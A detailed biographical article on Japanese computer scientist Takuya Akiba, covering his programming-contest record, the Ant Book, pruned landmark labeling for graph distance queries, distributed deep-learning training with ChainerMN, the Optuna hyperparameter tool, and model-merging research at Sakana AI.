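# Takuya Akiba: From Competitive Programming to Chief Scientist at Sakana AI

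## Programming contests, the Ant Book and graph algorithms

Takuya Akiba (秋葉拓哉, born 1988) is a Japanese computer scientist. By October 2026 he was Chief Scientist of Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo, where he ran the language-model team. As a student, he ranked among the world's strongest competitors in programming contests. Early in his career he also co-wrote a standard Japanese textbook on these contests and earned a doctorate in graph algorithms, which are methods for computing on networks.

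He earned a bachelor's degree in 2011, a master's in 2013 and a doctorate in 2015, all at the University of Tokyo. He then spent about a year as an assistant professor at the National Institute of Informatics, Japan's public research institute for computing. In 2016 he joined Preferred Networks, a Tokyo deep-learning company, and in 2018 he became an executive officer there. After some seven years of deep-learning research, he turned to generative AI, working at Stability AI and then at Sakana AI, where he was a research scientist by May 2024.

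### Losing to messy code

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and automatic tests check whether each program is correct and fast enough. The oldest major contest is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three who share one computer. The team that solves the most problems wins, with time taken as the tiebreaker. *日本プログラマのレベル向上* (2024), an article on the contest's place in Japan, explains that a wrong submission adds to a team's penalty if the team later solves that problem.

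Akiba started programming in his first year of junior high school and entering contests two or three years later. He had come to think that nobody his age programmed better, but then he lost a contest for high-school students, as he recounted in the University of Tokyo's *Putting skills to the test in the midst of changing technology* (2024). The winner was brilliant at mathematics but knew rather little about computers. The winner's code was untidy, but it outperformed Akiba's clean code because it used a better algorithm.

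A puzzle called "Ants" shows how large that difference can be. It appears in the first edition of Akiba's textbook, and *POJ No.1852 「Ants」問題文 (抜粋和訳)* (dmiyakawa, 2015) reproduces the problem statement from that edition. Some ants walk along a pole at one centimetre per second and fall off when they reach an end. The pole is too narrow for passing, so two ants that meet both turn round. Given the length of the pole and the position of each ant, but not the directions they face, the program must find the shortest and longest possible times before the last ant falls.

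The obvious program tries every combination of directions and simulates the collisions. Three ants have only eight combinations, but the problem allows a million ants. The number of combinations then has about 300,000 digits, so no computer will ever finish trying them all.

The solution treats the ants as interchangeable. If two of them meet and turn back, the pole looks exactly as it would if they had walked through each other, as the school programming club MCPT points out in its solution. Each ant can therefore be treated as walking straight to one end. On a pole of length 10 with ants at 2, 6 and 7, the ants need 2, 4 and 3 seconds to reach their nearer ends, so the pole is empty after 4 seconds at the earliest. They need 8, 6 and 7 seconds to reach their farther ends, so the latest possible time is 8 seconds. A program can find both numbers in one pass over the list, and its running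 time grows in proportion to the number of ants instead of doubling with each extra one.

### The Ant Book

The textbook プログラミングコンテストチャレンジブック (*Programming Contest Challenge Book*), which Japanese contestants call the Ant Book, teaches one technique at a time across three levels of difficulty. According to its contents list, the beginner's level starts with exhaustive search, then covers greedy methods, dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it), basic data structures, shortest paths and prime numbers. The intermediate level includes binary search, network flow and computational geometry, and the advanced level includes game theory, string search and ways to cut down a search.

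That makes the book closer to a training manual than to a university textbook on algorithms. Contestants have minutes to recognise what kind of problem they face, and the book's headings roughly list the possible kinds. Publishers in Korea, China and Taiwan have released translations, the best evidence of its reach outside Japan. Akiba's best-known research, described below, combines breadth-first search and pruning, two techniques the book teaches to beginners.

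### The contest record

Akiba competed for nearly ten years. His own list of results in the on-site finals of international contests runs as follows.

| Contest | Place (year) |
|---|---|
| TopCoder Open | 17th (2008), 9th (2009), 7th (2011), 4th (2012), 10th (2013) |
| Google Code Jam | 59th (2008), 9th (2010), 15th (2014) |
| ICFP Programming Contest | 2nd (2011), 1st (2013) |
| ICPC World Finals | 11th (2012) |
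| Facebook Hacker Cup | 9th (2012) |
| VK Cup | 34th (2012) |

TopCoder, then the busiest contest site, updated each entrant's rating after every contest. Akiba says his rating peaked at 3292 after 172 contests and ranked him fourth in the world, among tens of thousands of participants, on 1 April 2013. His ninth place at Google Code Jam is also self-reported.

Published standings support the ICPC result. PR Newswire's *Students from St Petersburg State University of Information Technology Mechanics Optics*, a release about the sponsored 2012 final in Warsaw, lists the University of Tokyo 11th of 112 teams, with a bronze medal. Harvard SEAS's *Harvard students grab silver ACM programming contest* gives the same order. The 112 teams were selected from more than 25,000 contestants.

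The 2013 win is the best documented, because the organisers wrote a paper about it. The ICFP contest accompanies an academic conference on functional programming and lasts 72 hours. Akiba entered with five others as Unagi, a team that won again in 2025. The five included Yoichi Iwata, Akiba's co-author on the graph research, and Naohiro Takahashi, founder of the Japanese contest site AtCoder. Knies reports in *Programming Contest Yields Surprising Results* that more than 300 teams took part.

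In each round, a team had to guess a secret program held on a server. The team could ask what the program returned for chosen inputs, and had five minutes to produce one that matched its output on every input. Each of the 1,820 rounds was worth one point. Unagi scored 1,696 and the runner-up 1,608, according to results copied in *icfpc-2013* by a rival team, Gritcenko, Panin and Tarasov.

Researchers at the time used general-purpose logic solvers for this kind of problem, and a leading tool could find programs of up to 16 instructions. Unagi knew this research but decided against the approach after some early experiments. The team instead wrote a nearly exhaustive search, did part of the computation in advance, and spread the work over about a thousand hours of rented computer time. Akiba, Imajo and colleagues report in *Calibrating Research in Program Synthesis Using 72,000 Hours of Programmer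 Time* that the best teams found programs of up to 51 instructions in under five minutes. The comparison slightly favors the contestants, because the server told them the size of each secret program and the operations in it, and Unagi tuned its search to quirks in the practice problems, which a general-purpose tool cannot do.

While at Preferred Networks, Akiba spoke with Takahashi in Dentsu-ho's *What are the key points for recruiting highly skilled IT talent*. Akiba called contest ratings a highly objective measure of algorithmic skill and of the ability to write short routines correctly, but added that the company turned down some applicants with high test scores and hired others with low ones.

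### A doctorate on large graphs

In his first two years at university, Akiba skipped classes to practise for contests. That changed when he entered the Department of Information Science, whose courses ranged from the theory of computation to building processors. He stayed there for graduate school and finished his doctorate in two years on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science.

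The university granted the degree on 24 March 2015, and Naoki Kobayashi chaired the examining committee of six. Akiba's thesis, *Pruned Labeling Algorithms: Unified Indexing Scheme for Graph Query Processing* (2015), is in English and also has a Japanese title, *枝刈りラベリング法による大規模グラフ上の体系的なクエリ処理*.

A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), such as people joined by friendships or web pages joined by hyperlinks. The distance between two vertices is the smallest number of edges on any route between them. Distances are useful in search. A social network can rank people with the same name by how close they are to the user, and a search engine can favour pages near the one the user is reading. Each ranking requires finding many distances while the user waits.

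Before Akiba's work there were two simple ways to find the distance between two vertices, but neither worked well on large graphs. One is to compute each distance on request by breadth-first search, which starts at one vertex, visits all its neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the target. This took more than a second per query on the largest graphs in his experiments. The other is to compute every distance beforehand and look them up in a table, which for a graph of 7.4 million vertices would have about 55 trillion entries.

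### How pruned landmark labeling works

Akiba, Iwata and Yoshida (2013), in *Fast Exact Shortest-Path Distance Queries on Large Networks by Pruned Landmark Labeling*, found a practical middle way. Every vertex gets a distance label, a short list of certain other vertices, here called hubs, with the distance to each. To find the distance between *s* and *t*, the program looks for hubs that appear in both labels, adds the two distances for each shared hub, and takes the smallest sum:

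query(*s*, *t*) = min { *d*(*s*, *v*) + *d*(*v*, *t*) : *v* is in both labels }

The answers are correct if every pair of vertices shares at least one hub that lies on a shortest path between them. Other researchers had used such labels for a decade. The hard part was choosing the hubs. Earlier methods did this by solving a separate optimisation problem, which was slow.

The 2013 method starts by treating every vertex as a hub. It runs a breadth-first search from each vertex in turn, most connected first, and writes the distance into the label of every vertex the search reaches. Run in full, these searches would rebuild the impossibly large table of distances between all pairs of vertices. To avoid this, the program checks the existing labels whenever the search from *v* reaches a vertex *u* at distance *δ*. If they already give *δ* or less for query(*v*, *u*), the program writes nothing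 at *u* and does not continue the search past it.

For example, suppose a five-vertex graph has the edges A–B, B–C, B–D and D–E. B has three neighbours and D has two, so the order is B, D, A, C, E.

The search from B has no earlier labels to use, so it reaches every vertex and writes five entries. The search from D starts by writing (D, 0) at D itself. It then reaches B at distance 1, but the existing labels already give query(D, B) = 1 + 0 = 1. The rule therefore applies, so B gets no entry and the search doesn't continue to A or C. The search also reaches E at distance 1. The existing labels give only the detour through B, with length 1 + 2 = 3, so E gets the entry (D, 1). The last three searches stop almost at once, each writing only its root's own entry.

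| Vertex | Search from B | Search from D | Searches from A, C and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (B, 1) | not reached | (A, 0) |
| B | (B, 0) | pruned | pruned |
| C | (B, 1) | not reached | (C, 0) |
| D | (B, 1) | (D, 0) | pruned |
| E | (B, 2) | (D, 1) | (E, 0) |

The labels hold 10 entries, compared with 25 in the full table. A and E share only hub B, so the distance between them is 1 + 2 = 3. D and E share two hubs, B and D. Going through B gives 1 + 2 = 3 and going through D gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the correct distance is the smaller value, 1.

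Pruning never loses a distance that a later query needs, and the proof goes roughly like this. Take any two connected vertices *s* and *t*. Among all vertices on shortest paths between them, let *v* be the earliest in the order. Suppose the rule had stopped the search from *v* somewhere on its way to *s*. Then some earlier hub *w* had already supplied a distance just as short, so *w* lies on a shortest path from *v* to *s*, and therefore on one from *s* to *t*. But *w* comes before *v*, which contradicts the choice of *v*. So the search from *v* reaches *s*, and for the same reason it reaches *t*. Both labels therefore contain *v* with its true distance, and the query returns the right sum.

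The order of the vertices affects only speed and size, but the effect is large. On a graph of 76,000 users of the review site Epinions, labels averaged 7,038 entries with a random order and 124 when vertices were ordered by number of neighbours. Social networks and web graphs have a few very well-connected vertices, and most shortest paths run through them. Once the first searches have covered those paths, later searches add little. In three test graphs, each new search added entries to the labels of fewer than 10 per cent of the vertices after 1,000 searches, and fewer than 1 per cent after 10,000.

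Pruning does little in the first few searches, so Akiba and his co-authors sped those up by running many at once. The distances to any vertex from the root and from one of the root's neighbours differ by at most one, so two bits can record whether the neighbour's distance is smaller, equal or larger. A processor that handles 64 bits in one operation can therefore search from a root and 64 of its neighbours simultaneously. With a suitable number of these combined searches, building the labels became two to ten times faster.

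### What the experiments showed

The authors tested the method on eleven real networks, using one core of a server with 48 gigabytes of memory. Five of them give the range:

| Graph | Vertices | Edges | Time to build labels | Size of labels | Time per query | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions users | 76,000 | 509,000 | 1.7 s | 32 MB | 0.5 µs | 7.4 ms |
| Wikipedia editors | 2.4 million | 4.7 million | 61 s | 1.0 GB | 0.6 µs | 197 ms |
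| Flickr users | 1.8 million | 23 million | 866 s | 4.0 GB | 2.6 µs | 361 ms |
| Film actors | 1.1 million | 114 million | 15,164 s | 12 GB | 15.6 µs | 1.2 s |
| Indochina web pages | 7.4 million | 194 million | 6,068 s | 22 GB | 4.1 µs | 1.5 s |

On the web graph, a query was about 360,000 times faster than a plain search, after an hour and 41 minutes of preparation. The two rival exact methods tested, one of them from an earlier paper by Akiba, failed on all six of the larger graphs because they ran out of memory or had not finished after a day. On a graph of the University of Notre Dame's web pages, though, one rival's labels took less than half the space of the new method's and allowed slightly faster queries, but preparing them took nearly three hours, compared with 4.5 seconds for the new method.

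Memory use is the obvious weakness, at 22 gigabytes for a graph of 7.4 million vertices. Akiba and colleagues listed smaller labels and support for graphs too big for main memory as future work. The table also shows that labels for the actors' graph took two and a half times as long to build as those for the web graph, even though the actors' graph has fewer vertices and edges. In the thesis, Akiba traced part of this difficulty to tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, though according to the abstract of *Pruned Labeling Algorithms*, tree-width captures the difficulty only to some extent.

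A third limit is that the labels describe the graph as it was when the program built them, but social networks change constantly. In 2014 the same three authors published a version for graphs that grow, which can also report the distance between two people at a past date (listed in Webis' *Takuya Akiba*). A further paper in 2016 (listed in the bibliography *Takuya Akiba*) covers "fully dynamic" graphs, which lose edges as well as gain them.

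Another variant, pruned highway labeling, applied the idea to road maps. The gain was smaller, since other methods could already answer queries on the entire US road network in under a microsecond. In their report (*審査の結果の要旨*), the examiners judged the road version's performance equal to or better than that of earlier methods. They seem to have valued the breadth of the idea most. Researchers had treated social networks, road maps and one-way reachability (whether any route exists) as separate problems with separate techniques. In his thesis, Akiba handled them all with one scheme by changing the search order and the contents of the labels. The examiners also noted that groups abroad had already begun to build on the work.

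### Leaving algorithms

This kind of research suited a contest programmer. Algorithm theorists usually want to prove why a method is fast, but that is difficult for real social networks, which are hard to describe exactly in mathematical terms. Measured results matter more, and Akiba told the University of Tokyo that "the program that runs the fastest wins."

After his doctorate he took the post at the National Institute of Informatics, intending to become a specialist in algorithms, but he left after about a year. In 2024 he told the university that he loved hard problems but that "the important problems were gradually being solved", while deep learning was starting to produce results and offered a chance of larger impact. In the earlier conversation in Dentsu-ho he put more weight on usefulness, saying that he wanted to apply his skills to problems in society and that AI looked like the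 most fiercely competitive field in which to do it. He was then an executive at Preferred Networks, the company he had moved to, and the article was about recruiting engineers, which may explain some of that emphasis. He also said he chose the company because he would work alongside world-class programmers. Its president, Toru Nishikawa, had been an ICPC finalist.

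## Preferred Networks and Stability AI: large-scale training and Optuna

Akiba had to learn deep learning from scratch when he joined Preferred Networks in 2016. He studied textbooks, papers and especially source code, which he described to the University of Tokyo as "the blueprint where everything is written." Much of his work at the company was on making deep learning faster, first by training one network on many processors and then by automating the choice of training settings.

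### Training one network on many processors

A neural network computes its answers from a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At each training step, the program runs some examples through the network and measures the error in its answers. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Finally, it moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

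new *θ* = *θ* − *μg*

Here *θ* is a parameter, *g* its gradient and *μ* the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program usually averages *g* over a minibatch of tens or hundreds of examples. Researchers call this stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The usual speed test was to train ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled images. This could take a week on a single graphics processor (GPU), as Akiba, Fukuda and Suzuki (2017) noted in *ChainerMN*. Such long waits limit how many ideas a researcher can try.

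The natural remedy is to split each minibatch among many GPUs, but the GPUs then have to exchange gradients at every step, which takes time. Keeping each GPU busy also requires a larger minibatch, so the network gets fewer updates from the same number of images. Ninety passes through ImageNet give about 450,000 updates with 256 images per step, but only about 3,500 with 32,768. The network may end up undertrained, or settle on parameters that work poorly on new images. For this reason, Akiba's *Performance of Distributed Deep Learning using ChainerMN* (2017) dismissed benchmarks that reported only the number of images processed per second.

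### ChainerMN and the choice of synchronous SGD

ChainerMN was an add-on to Chainer, the company's open-source deep-learning software. Every GPU holds a full copy of the network and computes a gradient from its own share of the minibatch. The GPUs then run Allreduce, a supercomputing routine that averages their gradients and gives each GPU the result. Suppose four GPUs compute gradients of 2, 4, 3 and 3 for a parameter with a value of 1.0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average is 3, so all four change the parameter to 0.7. Their copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one GPU had processed the whole minibatch.

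This is synchronous SGD, in which every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. In asynchronous SGD, each GPU sends its gradient without waiting for the others to a central server, which immediately updates the parameters and sends back the new values. But a GPU may still be computing a gradient for parameters that the others have already changed. To avoid this, *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016) proposed keeping the updates synchronous but adding a few spare workers and ignoring whichever gradients arrived last.

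By Akiba's own account, many people preferred asynchronous SGD in 2016, but he recognised early that synchronous SGD could suit tasks such as image classification better. He and his colleagues said they chose it because earlier experiments had found asynchronous training less stable and slower to converge, and because synchronous training could use communication software that supercomputer engineers had already optimised. By June 2017, *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, a Facebook paper by Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), already described synchronous training as commonplace.

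In January 2017, the company presented ChainerMN, which trained ResNet-50 about 100 times as fast on 128 GPUs as on one. With 128 GPUs, it was also faster than the rival systems MXNet, CNTK and TensorFlow, although MXNet and CNTK were faster on a single GPU. Akiba cautioned that the comparison might not be entirely fair, because his team had developed ChainerMN on the test machine and knew the other systems less well. Preferred Networks released the software on 9 May 2017. To adapt an existing Chainer program, users had to add a component for communication, a wrapper that averaged the gradients, and a line to divide up the data.

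### ImageNet in 15 minutes

Goyal and colleagues at Facebook had trained ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 GPUs, using minibatches of 8,192 images. Their main rule was to multiply the learning rate by *k* when the minibatch grows *k* times. One large step then replaces *k* small ones, and it ends in roughly the same place if the gradient barely changes over those small steps. That assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs (passes through the data). Even so, accuracy fell rapidly once minibatches grew much beyond 8,000 images.

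In November 2017 Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, went four times further. They used 1,024 GPUs with 32 images each, for a minibatch of 32,768. Facebook's rule would have set the learning rate at 12.8, compared with 0.1 for a minibatch of 256, and the main difficulty was again the start of training. The team made three changes:

- Training began with RMSprop, a method that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which restrains unusually large steps. The program then blended in ordinary SGD, which had half its full weight at epoch 10 and all of it by epoch 12.5. A sudden switch made the final result worse.
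- The SGD learning rate started at half of what Facebook's rule prescribed and stayed there for 40 epochs instead of 30.
- ResNet-50 rescales values inside the network using their mean and variance, and normally keeps running averages of these for use in testing. The running averages became inaccurate with such large minibatches, so the team used figures from the latest minibatch, averaged over all the GPUs.

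The GPUs also exchanged gradients in a less precise number format, which halved the data to send and seemed to cost little accuracy.

Over five runs, training took 898 seconds on average, just under 15 minutes, and the network classified 74.9 per cent of the test images correctly. Facebook's network reached 76.3 per cent, so the extra speed may have reduced accuracy, although other fast runs of the time reached only 75.0 to 75.3 per cent. Both teams used the same model of GPU and about 256 GPU-hours per run, but Akiba's team spread the work over four times as many GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Akiba recalls that this required debugging other companies' software and coping with hardware failures.

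Facebook's one-hour time was no longer the record by then. Preferred Networks (2017) gave the previous best as 31 minutes, on 1,600 Intel processors. Sony soon beat the new record, reaching 224 seconds on 2,100 newer GPUs, according to NVIDIA, and *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) reported 74.7 seconds.

Akiba next launched PFDet, a six-person project to apply the same methods to object detection, in which a network must both locate and name the objects in an image. Akiba, Kerola and colleagues (2018), in *PFDet*, trained their final model on 512 GPUs in 33 hours and came second in the Open Images contest, 0.03 points behind the winner's 58.66. Annotators had checked each image for only some kinds of object, so a face inside a box marked "person" might have no label, and ordinary training would train the network to treat it as background. PFDet ignored such cases, and its average score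 on the 47 affected kinds of object rose from 61.1 to 70.3. The team returned in 2019 and came third in instance segmentation (tracing each object's exact outline) and fourth in object detection, according to *Team PFDet's Methods for Open Images Challenge 2019* (2019).

### Optuna: a search space that grows as the program runs

Training a neural network also requires choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Most researchers did this by hand, and it took up much of their time. In the post that introduced Optuna, Akiba (2018) reported that existing tools for automating the search failed or were unstable on some of the company's machines. He also wanted to specify the settings inside the training program instead of in separate code.

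In Optuna, a trial is one run of the user's program with one set of hyperparameters, and a study is the whole search. Earlier tools required users to describe all the possible settings before the search began. With Optuna, the program defines each setting as it runs, so the value chosen for one can determine which settings come next. The Optuna paper (Akiba, Sano and colleagues, 2019) called this "define-by-run", a term from deep-learning software such as Chainer, which builds networks in a similar way.

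Suppose the user wants a network with one to four layers, each containing between 1 and 128 units. The program first asks Optuna for the number of layers, then runs a loop that asks for the width of each one. Four trials might go like this:

| Trial | Layers | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | – | – | – | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 60 | 20 | – | 4% |
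| 3 | 2 | 90 | 70 | – | – | 3% |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 110 | 8 | 30 | 8% |

A dash means the setting did not exist in that trial. The user's code describes about 270 million possible networks in only a few lines. Hyperopt, an older tool, can handle the same search, but its user must first write out the choices as a nested structure, with the second layer inside the first choice, the third inside the second, and so on. This is manageable for four layers but gets much worse when the program also chooses between different kinds of model, each with its own settings.

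### Choosing what to try and when to stop

Optuna's default search method is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE). *Fractal interpolation in the context of prediction accuracy optimization* (2024) explains that TPE starts with random trials, then divides the results into a good group and the rest. For each hyperparameter, it estimates how common each value is in the good group, *l*(*x*), and among the rest, *g*(*x*). It then favours values with a high *l*(*x*) compared with *g*(*x*).

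Optuna would still be choosing at random after four trials, but the table is enough to illustrate the principle. If trials 2 and 3 form the good group, the good values for the first width are 100 and 90, and the others are 40 and 15. The next trial would probably use a first width in the nineties. For the second width, the good values are 60 and 70, and the only other value is 110 because trial 1 had no second layer. If Optuna then suggests two layers, the program requests only two widths.

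In this form, TPE treats each setting separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a high learning rate that works only with a large minibatch. Other methods, such as CMA-ES, handle settings together. These are harder to use with define-by-run because the settings that will occur together aren't known in advance. Optuna therefore runs some trials first and uses the results to identify those settings.

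Optuna also saves time by pruning, which means stopping poor trials before they finish. The program reports its error during training, and at certain steps Optuna compares it with other trials' errors at the same step. Users can set it to check after steps 1, 4 and 16, for example, and continue only the best quarter of trials each time. Of 64 trials, 16 would pass the first check, 4 the second and 1 the third. If a full run takes 64 steps, the search takes 208 steps in total instead of 4,096.

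In practice, Optuna compares each trial with whatever results exist at that moment, so no machine has to wait for another. Early trials are therefore compared with few others and are less likely to be stopped. A stopped trial cannot resume, because that would require saving a copy of every unfinished network, so pruning can discard a network that starts slowly but would have performed best.

### What the Optuna experiments found

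Akiba and colleagues first compared search methods on 56 standard test problems, repeating each 80-trial search 30 times. Optuna used TPE for the first 40 trials and CMA-ES for the rest. It did significantly worse than random search on one problem, Hyperopt on one and SMAC3 on three. GPyOpt, which uses a slower statistical method, outperformed Optuna on 34.

GPyOpt took about twenty times as long per search as the other methods, but they needed only a few seconds, so the difference matters little when a single trial means hours of training. Akiba and colleagues accepted this and suggested methods like GPyOpt's for slow trials. Optuna's pruning and ease of use are therefore stronger arguments for it than the way it chooses values to try.

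The evidence for pruning is stronger. The team tuned eight hyperparameters of a small network that reads house numbers in photographs. They ran each search for four hours on one GPU and repeated it 40 times.

| Search method | Trials started, no pruning | Trials started, with pruning | Of which stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 35.8 | 1,278.6 | 1,271.5 |
| Random search | 36.0 | 1,119.3 | 1,111.3 |

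With pruning, TPE completed only about seven trials per search, compared with 36 without it, but it also started more than 1,200 others, stopped them early, and reached low error rates much sooner. Pruning also helped random search greatly. In another test with one, two, four and eight machines, the error after a given number of trials was nearly the same however many machines shared the work.

Optuna can tune any program that takes settings and returns a score. The team tried it on RocksDB, a data-storage program with over a hundred settings whose effects even its developers don't fully understand. Optuna searched 34 of them and cut the time for a test workload from 372 seconds to 30. In four hours it tried 937 combinations with pruning and 39 without. On FFmpeg, a video encoder, Optuna only matched the second-best of the developers' presets.

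### Optuna since Akiba left

Akiba proposed Optuna, wrote the first version and set up its development team. Preferred Networks and outside contributors have maintained it since he left in 2023. They released version 5 on 7 September 2026, together with Rustuna, a rewrite in the programming language Rust. Optuna's developers describe Rustuna as several to several hundred times faster when each trial takes little computing time. The current version is 5.1.0, from 16 November. Akiba's name is still in the author field of *optuna 5.1.0*, but he is not among the 24 contributors thanked in the notes for version 5.

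Some of the new work addresses limits of the original design. In version 5, TPE models settings jointly by default and accounts for unfinished trials when several machines search at once. According to Optuna's release notes, this is the first major change to the default search settings since version 1.5. Since version 4.4, a language-model assistant such as Claude can also run Optuna for users. *OptunaHub* (Ozaki, Watanabe and Yanase, 2026) describes a site where researchers share search methods that work with Optuna. Yanase also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

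### Management, recruiting and Kaggle

After ChainerMN, Akiba led the company's high-performance computing team. From 2018 he was Vice President of Machine Learning Infrastructure. By his account, he was responsible for teams totaling more than 20 engineers while the company built its own supercomputers and designed a processor, MN-Core.

He also interviewed programmers. In the conversation in Dentsu-ho, he said that applicants took a coding test first and that the interview started from the code they had written. If a passage looked odd, the interviewers asked whether the applicant had chosen that approach deliberately or couldn't think of another. They cared less about whether applicants could solve hard contest problems than about whether they chose sensible algorithms for ordinary ones, for example by considering running time. He thought contest training was still useful in deep learning,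 where progress comes from building and testing many ideas quickly and correctly. He added that to attract good engineers, a company has to offer work they find interesting, and its managers need to understand technology better.

Akiba kept competing himself, joining Kaggle, a site for data analysis and machine learning contests, in 2016. He became a Kaggle Grandmaster in 2019, with six gold medals, one of them won alone. According to Stability AI (2023), about 300 people in the world held the title in 2023, some 20 of them in Japan. He has since co-written two more books in Japanese: one on Kaggle's deep-learning contests, published by Kodansha, and *Optunaによるブラックボックス最適化* (*Black-Box Optimisation with Optuna*).

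### Stability AI Japan

Akiba joined Stability AI Japan as a Senior Research Scientist on 1 June 2023. Its parent company was best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the Japanese office was also building language models. It released its first, Japanese StableLM Alpha, in August. Meng Lee led that project, according to Stability AI's *Japanese StableLM, Marking Entry into International Language Model Market*.

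In his September talk *Stability AI Japanにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発*, Akiba (2023) described how the team built the model. It had seven billion parameters and was trained on 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), half Japanese and half English. The team started training with passages of 64 tokens and lengthened them to 2,048 over 20,000 steps, a method that had made smaller test runs steadier and more efficient. The team also tried an automatic method for choosing the mix of sources, but without success.

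In the same talk, Akiba asked whether it was better to mix the two languages from the start or to take a model trained on English and continue its pre-training in Japanese. The office used the second approach for its next models, in October. For Gamma, Akiba continued the pre-training of the French company Mistral's 7B model, according to Stability AI's *Japanese Stable LM Base Gamma 7B*. For Beta, which started from Meta's Llama 2, he and Lee jointly led development of the version with a Japanese vocabulary, according to Stability AI's *japanese stablelm base ja vocab beta 7b*.

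That October, in *LLMの開発は難しい?簡単?*, Akiba (2023) told an audience that building some kind of language model had become easy, since it meant finding GPUs, downloading data and running existing software with hardly any new code, but that building a better one was hard. He guessed that fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, would eventually make the largest difference.

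Other details of this job are scarce. The company's announcement and model pages do not show when he left, and the bibliography *Takuya Akiba* lists no papers dated 2022 to 2024. In the 2024 University of Tokyo interview, Naoto Horibe wrote that Akiba had "zero experience with Large Language Models" when he joined Sakana AI, which contradicts the record of his work on language models at Stability AI. The article names Stability AI among his earlier employers but does not mention that work.

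## Research at Sakana AI: merging models and searching for solutions

David Ha, a former head of Google Brain in Tokyo, founded Sakana AI with Ren Ito and Llion Jones, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. In a January 2025 talk, Akiba explained that the company tries to improve AI models with ideas from nature, such as evolution and collective intelligence. He was still at Stability AI in October 2023 but had joined Sakana AI by March 2024, when it released his paper on merging models. He calls himself a founding research scientist there. Much of his work at the company replaces manual trial and error with automatic search, as Optuna did for hyperparameters.

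### Merging models without training

Model merging makes a new model by combining the weights or layers of existing ones. It needs no training, so it takes little compute, and by early 2024 merged models dominated a public ranking of open language models. But the people making them mostly chose the mixing proportions by intuition.

The simplest method takes a weighted average of two models:

θnew = αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2

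Suppose a weight is 0.8 in a Japanese model and 0.2 in a mathematics model, and α is 0.75. The merged weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A program repeats this for each of the billions of weights. Both models need the same architecture so that every weight has a counterpart. In his talk, Akiba said the method basically fails unless both models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

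Averaging can also cancel out useful changes. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines two existing techniques, TIES and DARE, which work on the differences between each model and the shared base. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.5, 1.3 and 0.9 in three fine-tuned models. The changes are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.1. The dominant direction is upwards, so TIES ignores the −0.1 and averages the other two changes, giving a merged weight of 1.4. Before this step, DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

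Each source model then has two settings: the weight given to its changes and the share of them to keep. With three source models, there are six numbers to choose.

### Searching for a recipe

The team chose these numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It tests a batch of recipes scattered around a central guess, moves the centre towards the ones that did best, adjusts the spread, and repeats. Akiba and his co-authors ran it in Optuna for 1,000 trials, about nine per round. In each trial, they scored a newly merged model by the share of 1,069 Japanese-language mathematics problems it answered correctly.

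A second search kept the weights fixed and changed the route data takes through the layers of two models. With 64 layers to choose from at each of 60 steps, there are about 10<sup>109</sup> possible routes. The team reduced this number by placing all the layers in a row, repeating the row three times, and giving each of the 192 positions an on/off switch.

A layer may work badly on input from a model it was not trained with, so the search also tuned a scaling factor for each jump between layers. When the team removed these factors from a finished model, its accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent. The two searches can also be combined by using the model with merged weights as one of the two models in the layer search.

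### The Japanese mathematics test

All three source models descended from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma, the Japanese model, builds on the Gamma model that Akiba helped make at Stability AI. WizardMath and Abel were English-language models specialised in mathematics. The test had 250 school-level word problems, and an answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column gives the average score on nine tests of general Japanese.

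| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (% correct) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights (all three) | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged layers (Abel and Shisa Gamma) | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

The search clearly helped, since the same weight-merging technique scored only 35.2 with commonly used settings. Fine-tuning the source models on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2 at best and often damaged their general Japanese. The evidence for adding the layer search is weaker, because the difference between 52.0 and 55.2 is eight problems out of 250, which could be chance.

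The language rule accounts for some of the improvement. WizardMath solves 83.2 per cent of such problems in English, so its low score here doesn't mean it couldn't do the mathematics. In a similar experiment with larger models, the team found cases where the mathematics model reasoned correctly but in English, and the merged model simply switched to Japanese. Knowledge of Japan also mattered. One problem depended on the date of Setsubun, the day before the traditional start of spring. The merged model got it right, but WizardMath got it wrong even when the problem was translated into English.

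The merged model scored 70.5 for general Japanese ability, higher than one Japanese model ten times its size (68.3) but lower than another (71.5). About half of its gain over Shisa Gamma came from one of the nine tests, a mathematics task.

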